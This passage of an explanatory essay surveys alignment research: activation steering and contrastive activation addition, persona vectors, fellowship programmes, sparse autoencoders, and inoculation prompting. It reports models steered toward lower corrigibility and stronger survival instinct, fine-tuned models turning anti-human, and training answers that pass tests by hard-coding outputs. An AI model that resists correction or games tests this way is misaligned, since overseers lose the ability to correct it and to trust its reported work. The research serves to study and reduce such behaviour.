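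Turner's team made each steering vector by running two prompts through a language model and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Other researchers had already steered language models with added vectors, but they had found each vector through a slow numerical search. Turner's team could try a new one in minutes, and they published a notebook in which readers could try their own.

They disclosed that the "Love" example was the best of 30 attempts and that most of the others were the best of three. They also reported that they had searched for an hour for a vector that would make the model speak French and had not found one, and that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced somewhat unloving text. They hoped people might one day adjust a model's values this way, but thought the technique might prove useful only for small changes of style.

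Unlike a probe alone, steering can also give evidence that the later layers respond to a direction, if adding that direction to the activations changes the output as expected.

In *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, the team told forum readers that it had turned the GPT-2 work into a full paper with "a few systematic tests". The paper's final version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), also reports tests on newer models. When the team added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. To check whether the vector damaged the model, the team used sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings. The steered model predicted the wedding sentences better than the unsteered model did, and the others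 about as well.

The gains were smaller on a more practical task, reducing toxicity. On OPT, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of how awkwardly the text reads rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3, which was already less toxic, steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108.

### Averaging over many pairs

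A vector from a single pair of prompts contains every difference between them, so one made from "Love" and "Hate" reflects spelling and number of tokens as well as sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour of interest and the other with the letter for its opposite. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and consenting counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction.

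Suppose that a layer has only three activations per token. In the first question, the corrigible answer is A. The activations at the answer letter are (2, 5, 1) for A and (1, 1, 1) for B, so the difference is (1, 4, 0). In the second question, the corrigible answer is B. The activations are (1, 6, 3) for B and (2, 2, 3) for A, so the difference is (−1, 4, 0). The steering vector is the average:

v = ½ [(1, 4, 0) + (−1, 4, 0)] = (0, 4, 0)

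The first activation depends only on the letter, and it cancels because the corrigible answer is A once and B once. The third depends on the question, which both answers share, so it cancels within each pair. This leaves only the second, which tracks corrigibility.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

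h′ = h + αv

If h is (3, 1, 2), then α = 1 gives (3, 5, 2), which makes the model more corrigible, and α = −1 gives (3, −3, 2), which makes it less corrigible. In a real model, with thousands of activations per token, no single activation is likely to represent corrigibility, and the unwanted differences cancel only approximately.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight chatbot that Meta had already trained with RLHF. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, across 50 questions that the team had not used to make the vectors.

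| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Steering worked in both directions for every behaviour except sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which fell slightly when the team added the sycophancy vector. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the model's free-form answers, and they write that the vectors moved all seven behaviours as intended. Their figures for the 7-billion-parameter model don't quite support this. Adding the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62, and the rating for coordinating with other AIs rose whether they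 added or subtracted its vector.

Steering could add to the effect of an instruction. When the prompt told the larger model to be corrigible, the probability of a corrigible answer was 0.79, and the vector raised it to 0.93. The team acknowledged that a better prompt might have worked equally well.

The side effects were small but perhaps not as small as the paper suggests. On general-knowledge questions with two options, the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The team judged the difference insignificant, but guessing would give 0.5, so the worst vector removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Larger multipliers also made the model's writing worse, which limited how strongly the team could steer.

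Turner co-authored the CAA paper, which describes his earlier method as inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the choice of prompt. The paper also reached readers beyond the alignment forums. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs one of the main conferences on language processing, published it in 2024 with its first author under the surname Rimsky. The paper (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) received an Outstanding Paper Award and a second award for work on ethics, bias and fairness.

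### Doubts about reliability

CAA became a common starting point for other experiments, several of which examine when it fails. One problem is that it adds the same amount whatever the activations already contain, so the same multiplier can have different effects in different contexts. In the example above, a prompt with 1 in the second position ends up with 5, while one with 5 ends up with 9. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of CAA and proposes a formula with extra terms.

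Another doubt is whether a vector built from answer letters controls the behaviour itself or only how the model picks an answer in a particular format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests this by applying the same vector to questions that encode their answers differently. The researchers choose the vector, layer, token position and strength before seeing any test results, so they can't pick the settings that happen to work. They also compare each vector with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors change the answers just as much, the effect can't be attributed to the direction's supposed meaning.

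*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric properties of the activations that predict whether a CAA vector will work. *OPIUM* (2026) optimises a CAA vector to reduce steering's side effects and stop the model refusing harmless requests. Optimising the vector gives up some of the simplicity that first made steering attractive, since Turner's team had presented needing no optimisation as an advantage.

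### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a way to build the pairs automatically. A researcher supplies the name and a short description of a character trait, and the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two sets of responses. The team focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and tested the method on two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

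The experiments dealt with a problem in fine-tuning, where training on one kind of bad example can change a model's behaviour much more widely. When the team trained one model on wrong answers to mathematics questions, the model became more evil and sycophantic and made up more information. Subtracting the persona vectors after training reversed these changes but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

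The more surprising remedy was to add the unwanted vector during training, which Anthropic calls preventative steering and compares to a vaccine. Suppose the second activation in the earlier example tracks flattery. It starts at 1, but the model would best reproduce flattering training answers if it were at 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activation reaches 5. If the researcher adds 4 to it throughout training, it is already at 5, and changing the weights would not improve the fit. When training ends, she stops adding the 4 and the activation returns to 1. In Anthropic's experiments, this largely kept the bad traits from developing and had little or no effect on MMLU scores. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, pursues a similar idea with written instructions instead of vectors.

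The team also used persona vectors to screen training data. They searched a large public collection of chatbot conversations and selected samples that activated a trait's vector unusually strongly. Models trained on those samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. Some of the samples had looked harmless to people and to a language model acting as judge. For example, requests for romantic role play activated the sycophancy vector.

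Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* later applied the same kind of subtraction to a model's whole character. The researchers had three larger open-weight models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded their activations. The axis runs from the average of these characters to the helpful assistant that companies train their chatbots to be. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and in philosophical discussions about AI.

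The researchers then limited this drift by measuring the normal range of activations along the axis and capping only those about to leave it. This avoids CAA's problem of adding the same amount everywhere. In a test of 1,100 attempts to get harmful answers by giving the model a different persona, steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses. Capping worked about as well, cutting the rate by roughly half without lowering the models' scores on capability tests.

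In both projects, Anthropic developed steering but experimented on other companies' open-weight models, so neither counts as adoption. The projects don't show whether Anthropic also steers its own Claude models when training or testing them for release.

### The fellowship projects among these papers

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to researchers working on risks from AI and other threats, paid for the original GPT-2 work, and Turner had the idea, so it was not an ordinary fellowship project. The final paper by Turner and colleagues has seven authors, one of whom, Ulisse Mini, lists MATS as his affiliation.

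Fellowships played a larger part in the later work. Panickssery and colleagues thank the MATS team for supporting the project on Llama 2. Anthropic says participants in its Fellows Program led the persona vectors research, and the *Assistant Axis* project ran through both programmes. Six of the eleven authors on the inoculation prompting work came from MATS.

CAA was well suited to a newcomer with limited time. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, and Anthropic had published most of the questions. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. A fellow could run an experiment, see it fail and try another the same day, which nobody could do with ARC's search for a formal theory of explanations.

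These links also somewhat weaken the evidence of uptake. Turner co-wrote both the GPT-2 and CAA papers, so the second was not an independent test of his idea. Three of the CAA paper's six authors, including Panickssery, list Anthropic as their affiliation, and the persona vectors project took place there. The later tests of CAA's reliability are more useful for judging whether steering works, because their purpose was to find its limits.

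### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and the tenth ran in summer 2026. One former fellow described the programme as two months in which he could concentrate entirely on his work. MATS pays fellows a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and alumni say it also provides an office, housing and food.

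For the 2026 cohort, MATS reports about 2,200 applications and 120 offers, or about one offer for every 18 applicants. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and about 600 applicants went on to the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors or groups of mentors, called streams. Each stream ranked its own applicants, and those at the top got offers. In earlier years, the streams had also done the initial review.

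So mentors have the last word on who gets in, but their subjects already matter before they see an application. For experimental research, MATS calculated each applicant's score as

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

It multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants each get 80 on all three parts, but one has directly relevant experience and the other has distant experience. The first has a total of 80, and the second has 0.50 × 0.60 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64.

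This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly on a mentor's project, but it disadvantages people with unusual research backgrounds, even if their research was just as good. Fellows may still have some freedom over the project once they arrive. Alumni recall writing research proposals during the programme, and one complained that the proposal and a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time away from research.

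Anthropic launched the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024, according to the archive of its *Alignment Science Blog*, and described it as a pilot meant to speed up safety research and develop new researchers. A year later, it invited applications for 2026. The programme differs from MATS mainly in that a single lab runs it. Fellows have the company's researchers nearby, which may make it easier for their results to reach the people who train Claude, but a subject that nobody at Anthropic finds interesting has no obvious place there. The two programmes can also work together, as they did on the *Assistant Axis* project.

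### Where the alumni go

In autumn 2024, MATS published a survey of participants in its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Another 1.4% said they worked on making AI more capable. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

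Alumni who have left the field or had a bad experience are probably less likely to answer such a survey. The true share could be anywhere from 36% (0.78 × 0.46), if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were, and the survey does little to narrow that range. "Independent research" is also a broad category, and one respondent who had spent years applying for safety jobs found living on short grants too stressful.

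In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, although "possibly" is a weak claim. Meeting people seems to have mattered a great deal, since 63% found a research collaborator through the programme. Fellow participants were rated as a major source of value by 82% of respondents, and mentors by 72%. But one respondent said that the experience had left him feeling he had no place in the field, and another thought he might have become a better engineer by staying in his old job.

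A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 self-selected respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The employer figures are also hard to use. The summary gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more, but the table beneath it lists 83 to 100% for each cohort, and another 50 to 100% at leading AI labs. The groups must overlap, so the survey can't show how many fellows go to labs and how many to nonprofits.

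The summary and the table also differ on how MATS helped. According to the summary, alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger CV. In the table, better research or technical skills come first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

Publication records are better evidence because they depend less on who chooses to answer. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers by fellows from the fifth cohort onwards. In the fifth to seventh cohorts, 146 of the 199 people listed (73%) had at least one publication. Only 12 of the 87 people in the ninth cohort did, but they had had about six months to publish. MATS cautions that publication is a narrow measure of success. The counts also can't show what these people would have published without the fellowship, since MATS selects applicants partly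 for their research ability.

### Mentors' subjects and newcomers' ideas

One can argue from this record that fellowships mostly lead to more of the research that established people already want done. A mentor with a promising method gets one or more capable assistants, who learn the method, publish on it and may later teach it to others. Fellows also learn what to consider important. One MATS alumnus said the most valuable part of the programme was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. That is a good education, but if many people learn from the same mentors, they may come to overlook the same things.

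The short duration could narrow the range further. A fellow who needs results within a few months has good reason to choose an experiment on an open-weight model over a theoretical problem that might take years and produce nothing. Steering a model and training a sparse autoencoder on its activations are both natural choices. Few newcomers could spend fifteen months on one theoretical programme, as the former ARC theorist did.

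The reply is that without fellowships many of these people would not have done alignment research. In MATS's first survey, 40% of respondents had no degree above a bachelor's, and only 20% had a doctorate. The programme gave them a salary, colleagues and someone to tell them when an experiment was badly designed. Its hundred mentors cover many subjects, and theory and policy have separate tracks. Each mentor has too few fellows to shape an entire cohort. Projects can also continue after the fellowship. One alumnus was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project, and the low publication count for the ninth cohort suggests that most papers take more than six months to appear.

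Fellows also do follow-up work that many forum ideas never receive. The GPT-2 post began with a striking example picked from 30 attempts. The Llama 2 project instead tested seven behaviours with fixed sets of questions, and the results showed where steering failed. An alumnus describing his plans told MATS that he didn't want to publish a write-up, collect some LessWrong votes and see the work forgotten. He wanted his work to connect with other people's, and a programme that puts newcomers next to established researchers makes that easier.

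Fellowships can widen the range of people who do alignment research while narrowing the range of subjects they work on. There is fairly good evidence that they bring in a wider range of people, but little evidence on whether they narrow the subjects. MATS's scoring rule marks applicants down if their interests are far from the mentors', but the rule doesn't show how many good ideas the program loses that way. To find out, someone would have to compare what applicants wanted to study with what fellows ended up studying, and also follow the rejected applicants.

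Steering started outside this selection process. Turner's team had a grant, an old model that anyone could download and a forum where it could publish both successes and failures. An idea without a mentor can still start this way if someone funds the first experiments.

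## Sparse autoencoders: fast growth, then doubts about usefulness

A researcher who builds a probe or a steering vector has to decide in advance what to look for, such as truth or flattery. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list the concepts a model uses, without anyone naming them first. Three researchers posted a simple version on the forums in December 2022, and by the summer of 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on their own language models. In March 2025 the DeepMind team wrote that it was giving this research lower priority, partly because ordinary probes had outperformed SAEs on a practical task.

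### More features than neurons

Examining a model's neurons one at a time often fails to reveal its concepts, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) discusses a suspected cause called superposition. A model may need to represent more features, or properties of a text, than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, so that one neuron contributes to many features.

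Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model has to represent three subjects: cats, contracts and rain. It uses the direction (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for contracts and (0.6, 0.8) for rain. A text that is strongly about rain produces the activations (3, 4), which is 5 times the rain direction. The first neuron is active for both cats and rain, and the second for both contracts and rain, so a person looking at either neuron alone couldn't tell which subject the text was about. The arrangement still works as long as few texts are about all three subjects at once.

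An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this. Its encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, usually much longer than h. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up one direction d for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise

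‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Two combinations of features rebuild the rain text's activations exactly. One is 3 times cats plus 4 times contracts, for a total strength of 7, and the other is 5 times rain. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using rain alone. The encoder can detect rain by computing 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 20. For the rain text, this gives 9 + 16 − 20 = 5. An equally strong text about cats, (5, 0), gives −5, which ReLU turns into zero, and one about contracts, (0, 5), gives zero.

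An SAE is trained without labels for concepts such as rain. After training, a researcher reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature, or has a language model do it.

### From a forum post to three labs

Sharkey, Millidge and Braun (2022), who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, were following up Anthropic's recent results on superposition. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they tried the method on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They were surprised that such a simple method could recover the features.

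*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a replication of Conjecture's experiment on artificial data. It reports that Conjecture had called its own post an interim report and that the method still struggled on real models. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the replication team wrote their own and published it for others to test and extend. The post also mentions two more replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

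Bricken, who had commented on a draft of the December report, became the first author of Anthropic's own paper on SAEs in autumn 2023. His team trained SAEs with up to about 131,000 features on a 512-neuron layer of a tiny language model. A few weeks earlier, Huben and colleagues had posted a preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which reported that SAE features located what a model uses for a given task more precisely than other methods did. Lee Sharkey was a co-author, and a forum user later recalled that Hoagy Cunningham had been working on SAEs at MATS. The two papers support each other less than their timing suggests, because both groups had started from the same Anthropic research and had ties to the same forum report.

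The labs then moved to bigger models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024, and that OpenAI published a paper on scaling and evaluating SAEs. Google DeepMind worked on a design problem: the penalty in the formula above makes features look weaker than they are. In the rain example, a strength of 4.95 has a lower total loss than the correct value of 5, because it increases the error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are.

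Some of these researchers had worked on ELK or related problems. Vikrant Varma, who had entered the ELK contest, co-wrote both DeepMind papers. Leo Gao and Jan Leike were among the OpenAI authors.

### Ready-made SAEs and shared tools

Training an SAE on a large model is expensive, and at first every group had to train its own. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* made more than 400 trained SAEs available to anyone. They covered every layer of two open-weight models and contained over 30 million features. Earlier research had mostly dealt with tiny models or single layers of bigger ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*.

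Newcomers could examine features without writing code. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* introduced a website where users could type in text and see whether a feature's response matched its label. The site started with SAEs that Joseph Bloom, an individual researcher, had trained on the small version of GPT-2, and it offered automatic explanations of their features. It now hosts SAEs from OpenAI, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and Fudan University, among others. Decode Research, the group behind the site, later released its code so that anyone could run a private copy on their own models. The group also maintains SAELens, a software library for working with SAEs. MATS counts the founding of Decode Research among the results of its summer 2024 cohort, because one of the fellows was a co-founder.

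Companies also took up SAEs. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes SAEs that the company gave away and used in Ember, its commercial tool for inspecting and controlling models. Selling Ember doesn't count as adoption because Goodfire wasn't releasing its own model.

With these tools, someone could start an experiment on an SAE within days of first reading about the method.

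No yearly count of SAE papers is good enough to show how fast the subject grew. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies on SAEs in language technology, of which 1 was published in 2023, 18 in 2024, 53 in 2025 and 66 in 2026. They warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and when a conference published a preprint the year after it first appeared, they used the later date.

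In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted more systematically, but for a broader subject. They extracted keywords from every main-track paper at five large AI conferences. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes SAEs, was a keyword in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences grew by more than 60% over those two years, so the topic's share of papers rose nearly fivefold. SAEs were probably a large part of this growth, but the keywords don't show how large.

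### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, who published their doubts about SAEs in March 2025, had put a great deal of work into them, including Gemma Scope. The team had no list of a model's true features to check their results against, so they couldn't tell how well SAEs worked. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, SAEs should already roughly match simpler methods on some useful task.

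The team chose the task of detecting requests for harmful help. They took harmful and harmless prompts from public datasets and made many of them misleading. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful prompts. They turned other harmful prompts into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that hadn't appeared in training.

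An ordinary linear probe reads all of a layer's activations. The team expected a probe that reads only a few SAE features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn spurious patterns in the training data.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 features, it handled familiar kinds of prompt well but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Some of the SAEs had not been trained on a model's side of a conversation, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

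The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, and these too did significantly worse on new prompts. So the SAE was losing information about harmful intent before anyone chose which features to use, which helps explain the result.

The SAEs did help in one way, because their features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because an ordinary probe might otherwise have learned the formatting and failed on new prompts.

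The team didn't base its decision on this experiment alone. Other groups had reported disappointing results on steering and on making models forget hazardous knowledge, and most of the successes seemed contrived. SAEs also had known defects, such as absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and a text about a dog activates both, giving (1, 1). Separate features for the two would need strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would need a strength of only 1.41. The penalty on total strength therefore favours a "dog" feature that also carries the information about animals. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on texts about dogs, so anyone using it to find texts about animals will miss them.

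Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs probably wouldn't transform interpretability and that the field had put too much effort into them. They said they would stop fundamental research on SAEs for now but keep using them as a tool, and would welcome work on the known defects. LessWrong's moderators promoted the post and praised its negative results and how carefully the team described its change of mind.

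### Simple probes and random features

A month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had reported similar results across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared probes built on SAE features with standard methods such as logistic regression, the kind of linear probe DeepMind used. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but logistic regression did better on average in each kind of setting they tried. They also tested whether adding SAEs to a researcher's existing methods would help. According to the abstract, they found no combination of SAEs and standard methods that consistently beat combining the standard methods alone.

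In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers acknowledged that they had wanted SAEs to win, but wrote that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. One of the advantages that disappeared was spotting errors in a dataset, which DeepMind's team counted as a success.

SAEs have also done badly at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of how well researchers can control which language a Llama model answers in. A vector made by subtracting average activations, much like the steering vectors in the Llama 2 work, scored 84.5, while a similar vector made from SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so SAEs may not account for the whole difference. On AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

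These results all concern usefulness, but later experiments also cast doubt on whether SAEs describe models correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The SAEs' quality scores were broadly similar to those on trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs in which either the feature directions or the pattern of active features was random. These partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, so the scores hardly show whether an SAE has learned its features. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones; 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing with a few features; and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on changing a model's behaviour by editing features.

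*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, the kind of experiment SAE research began with. The conference version reports that three of the four modern designs tested captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations fairly well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions used to generate the data. The result doesn't settle how well SAEs work on language models, because it depends on how the researchers generated the artificial data.

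### The case for keeping SAEs

The most detailed reply to DeepMind came from Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, in an exchange copied into the comments on the post. He thought the probing experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept and nothing missing, might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment instead showed that classifiers don't necessarily generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

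Another commenter argued that the comparison was unfair. If people define "harmful" and label examples of it, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding their definition. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly, and the SAE may have found that one. The commenter thought a better test would be to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse.

Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team agreed that better tasks were possible but still thought the result mattered. If people want to detect harmful intent, and a probe that takes little compute does it while an SAE doesn't, he thought that counted against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted an SAE result slightly below the probe's, but the gap was large. He said members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

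Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. One of his examples is essentially ELK's problem of telling the direct translator from the human simulator. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the difference, while a person can inspect SAE features and remove the unwanted ones without labels.

Marks and his colleagues had tried using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to fix a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. When they removed the SAE features related to gender, the classifier relied on it less. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks conceded that this made him less confident the method would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument for it was sound. A reader asked whether people would ever face such a case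 in practice, since anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect the missing examples instead.

Nanda was particularly excited about tasks in which people debug or try to understand a model, and said this was partly because of an auditing game Marks had helped design. In the game, investigators look for a hidden flaw that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Investigators need the SAE only to find things worth checking. But even in the game, searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. Auditing a model before release would also be harder, because nobody would know whether there was a flaw to find.

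The two sides ended up agreeing on more than the post's reception might suggest. A colleague of Nanda's described SAEs as a useful way of sorting activations into groups, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of such methods, but doubted that they reveal the directions a model really uses. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way. He recognised that many others had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate account of everything a model computes, and thought those people had reason to change their minds.

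### SAEs in 2026

Researchers have continued to work on SAEs, including at Google DeepMind, which had made them a lower priority. In December 2025 the lab released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family of models. Nearly half of the studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey date from 2026, although many may have begun before the negative results appeared.

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a much more modest role for SAEs than people hoped for in 2023. They advise researchers who know what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned probe, and those who want to control a model's output to try an ordinary steering vector first. SAEs make more sense for researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for, or who want to ask many questions about the same set of features. For studying a particular computation, the survey also suggests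 individual neurons as an alternative, citing recent work that found sparse, traceable computations in the neurons that SAEs were designed to replace.

Neuronpedia was still adding SAEs in 2026, but its announcements gave more prominence to newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. Some researchers have turned to testing the benchmarks themselves, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

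*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still cites the 2022 forum report, alongside the papers from Anthropic and from Huben and colleagues. Few forum posts presenting an unfinished method have received as much follow-up work, or as much criticism in that work.

### A large following as evidence

In early 2025, the number of people working on SAEs was weak evidence that SAEs were useful, though an outsider could reasonably have thought otherwise. Three leading labs had invested in them, and independent groups kept publishing new versions. But most of these studies judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how well they rebuilt activations, as Kantamneni and colleagues complained at the time. If fifty papers rely on a score that a partly random SAE can nearly match, they provide little more evidence of usefulness than one such paper.

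The tools also attracted people for reasons unrelated to whether the method was right. An SAE always produces features, and some will have convincing-looking labels, so a newcomer could expect to have something to show within a few weeks. The experience of Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that this could distort the published record. They got promising results several times and gave up on them only after looking hard for a better alternative. A group with less time or patience might have published those results.

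The same openness made the method easier to refute. DeepMind's negative results came from SAEs in its own public collection, so anyone who doubted them could have run the comparison on the same features. Debate and ARC's programme have never had as many people able to check them. It still took more than two years from the forum report, and about eighteen months from the autumn 2023 papers, for two groups to publish thorough comparisons with simple probes.

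A count of followers also doesn't separate supporters from critics. The survey's total of 138 studies includes critical work such as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the experiments on random models and the sanity checks.

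## Inoculation prompting: from fellowship projects to the training of Claude

Inoculation prompting is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. A developer who expects a model to pick up a bad habit from its training data adds a sentence to the training prompts asking for that habit, then leaves the sentence out after training. Two groups, mostly fellows and nonprofit researchers, published papers on the technique in October 2025. By November, Anthropic said it was already using it to train Claude.

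### Emergent misalignment

Both papers build on a surprising result from earlier that year. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to do this, as expected, but they also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by expressing anti-human views.

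The usual test for this is a set of eight open-ended questions from Betley's group. For *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question and had another language model score them from 0 to 100. They discarded incoherent answers and counted those with an alignment score below 50 as misaligned. A model can do badly on this test and still answer acceptably most of the time. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), 11% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned.

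Betley and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for insecure code for educational purposes. According to the LessWrong announcement of the two October papers, training on insecure code with these prompts did not make the model misaligned. So the bad code alone couldn't explain the wider misbehaviour. Writing insecure code looks cooperative if the user asked for it, but slipping it into an unsuspecting user's program looks malicious, and a model may learn the malice along with the code.

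### Asking for the cheating

Wichers and colleagues apply this reasoning to cheating on tests. Suppose a training prompt asks for a function that returns the first element of each list it receives, and includes one test in which the lists (1, 2) and (3) should produce 1 and 3. The answer in the training data always returns 1 and 3, so it passes the test but is otherwise useless. A model fine-tuned on many such answers learns to cheat on other tests too.

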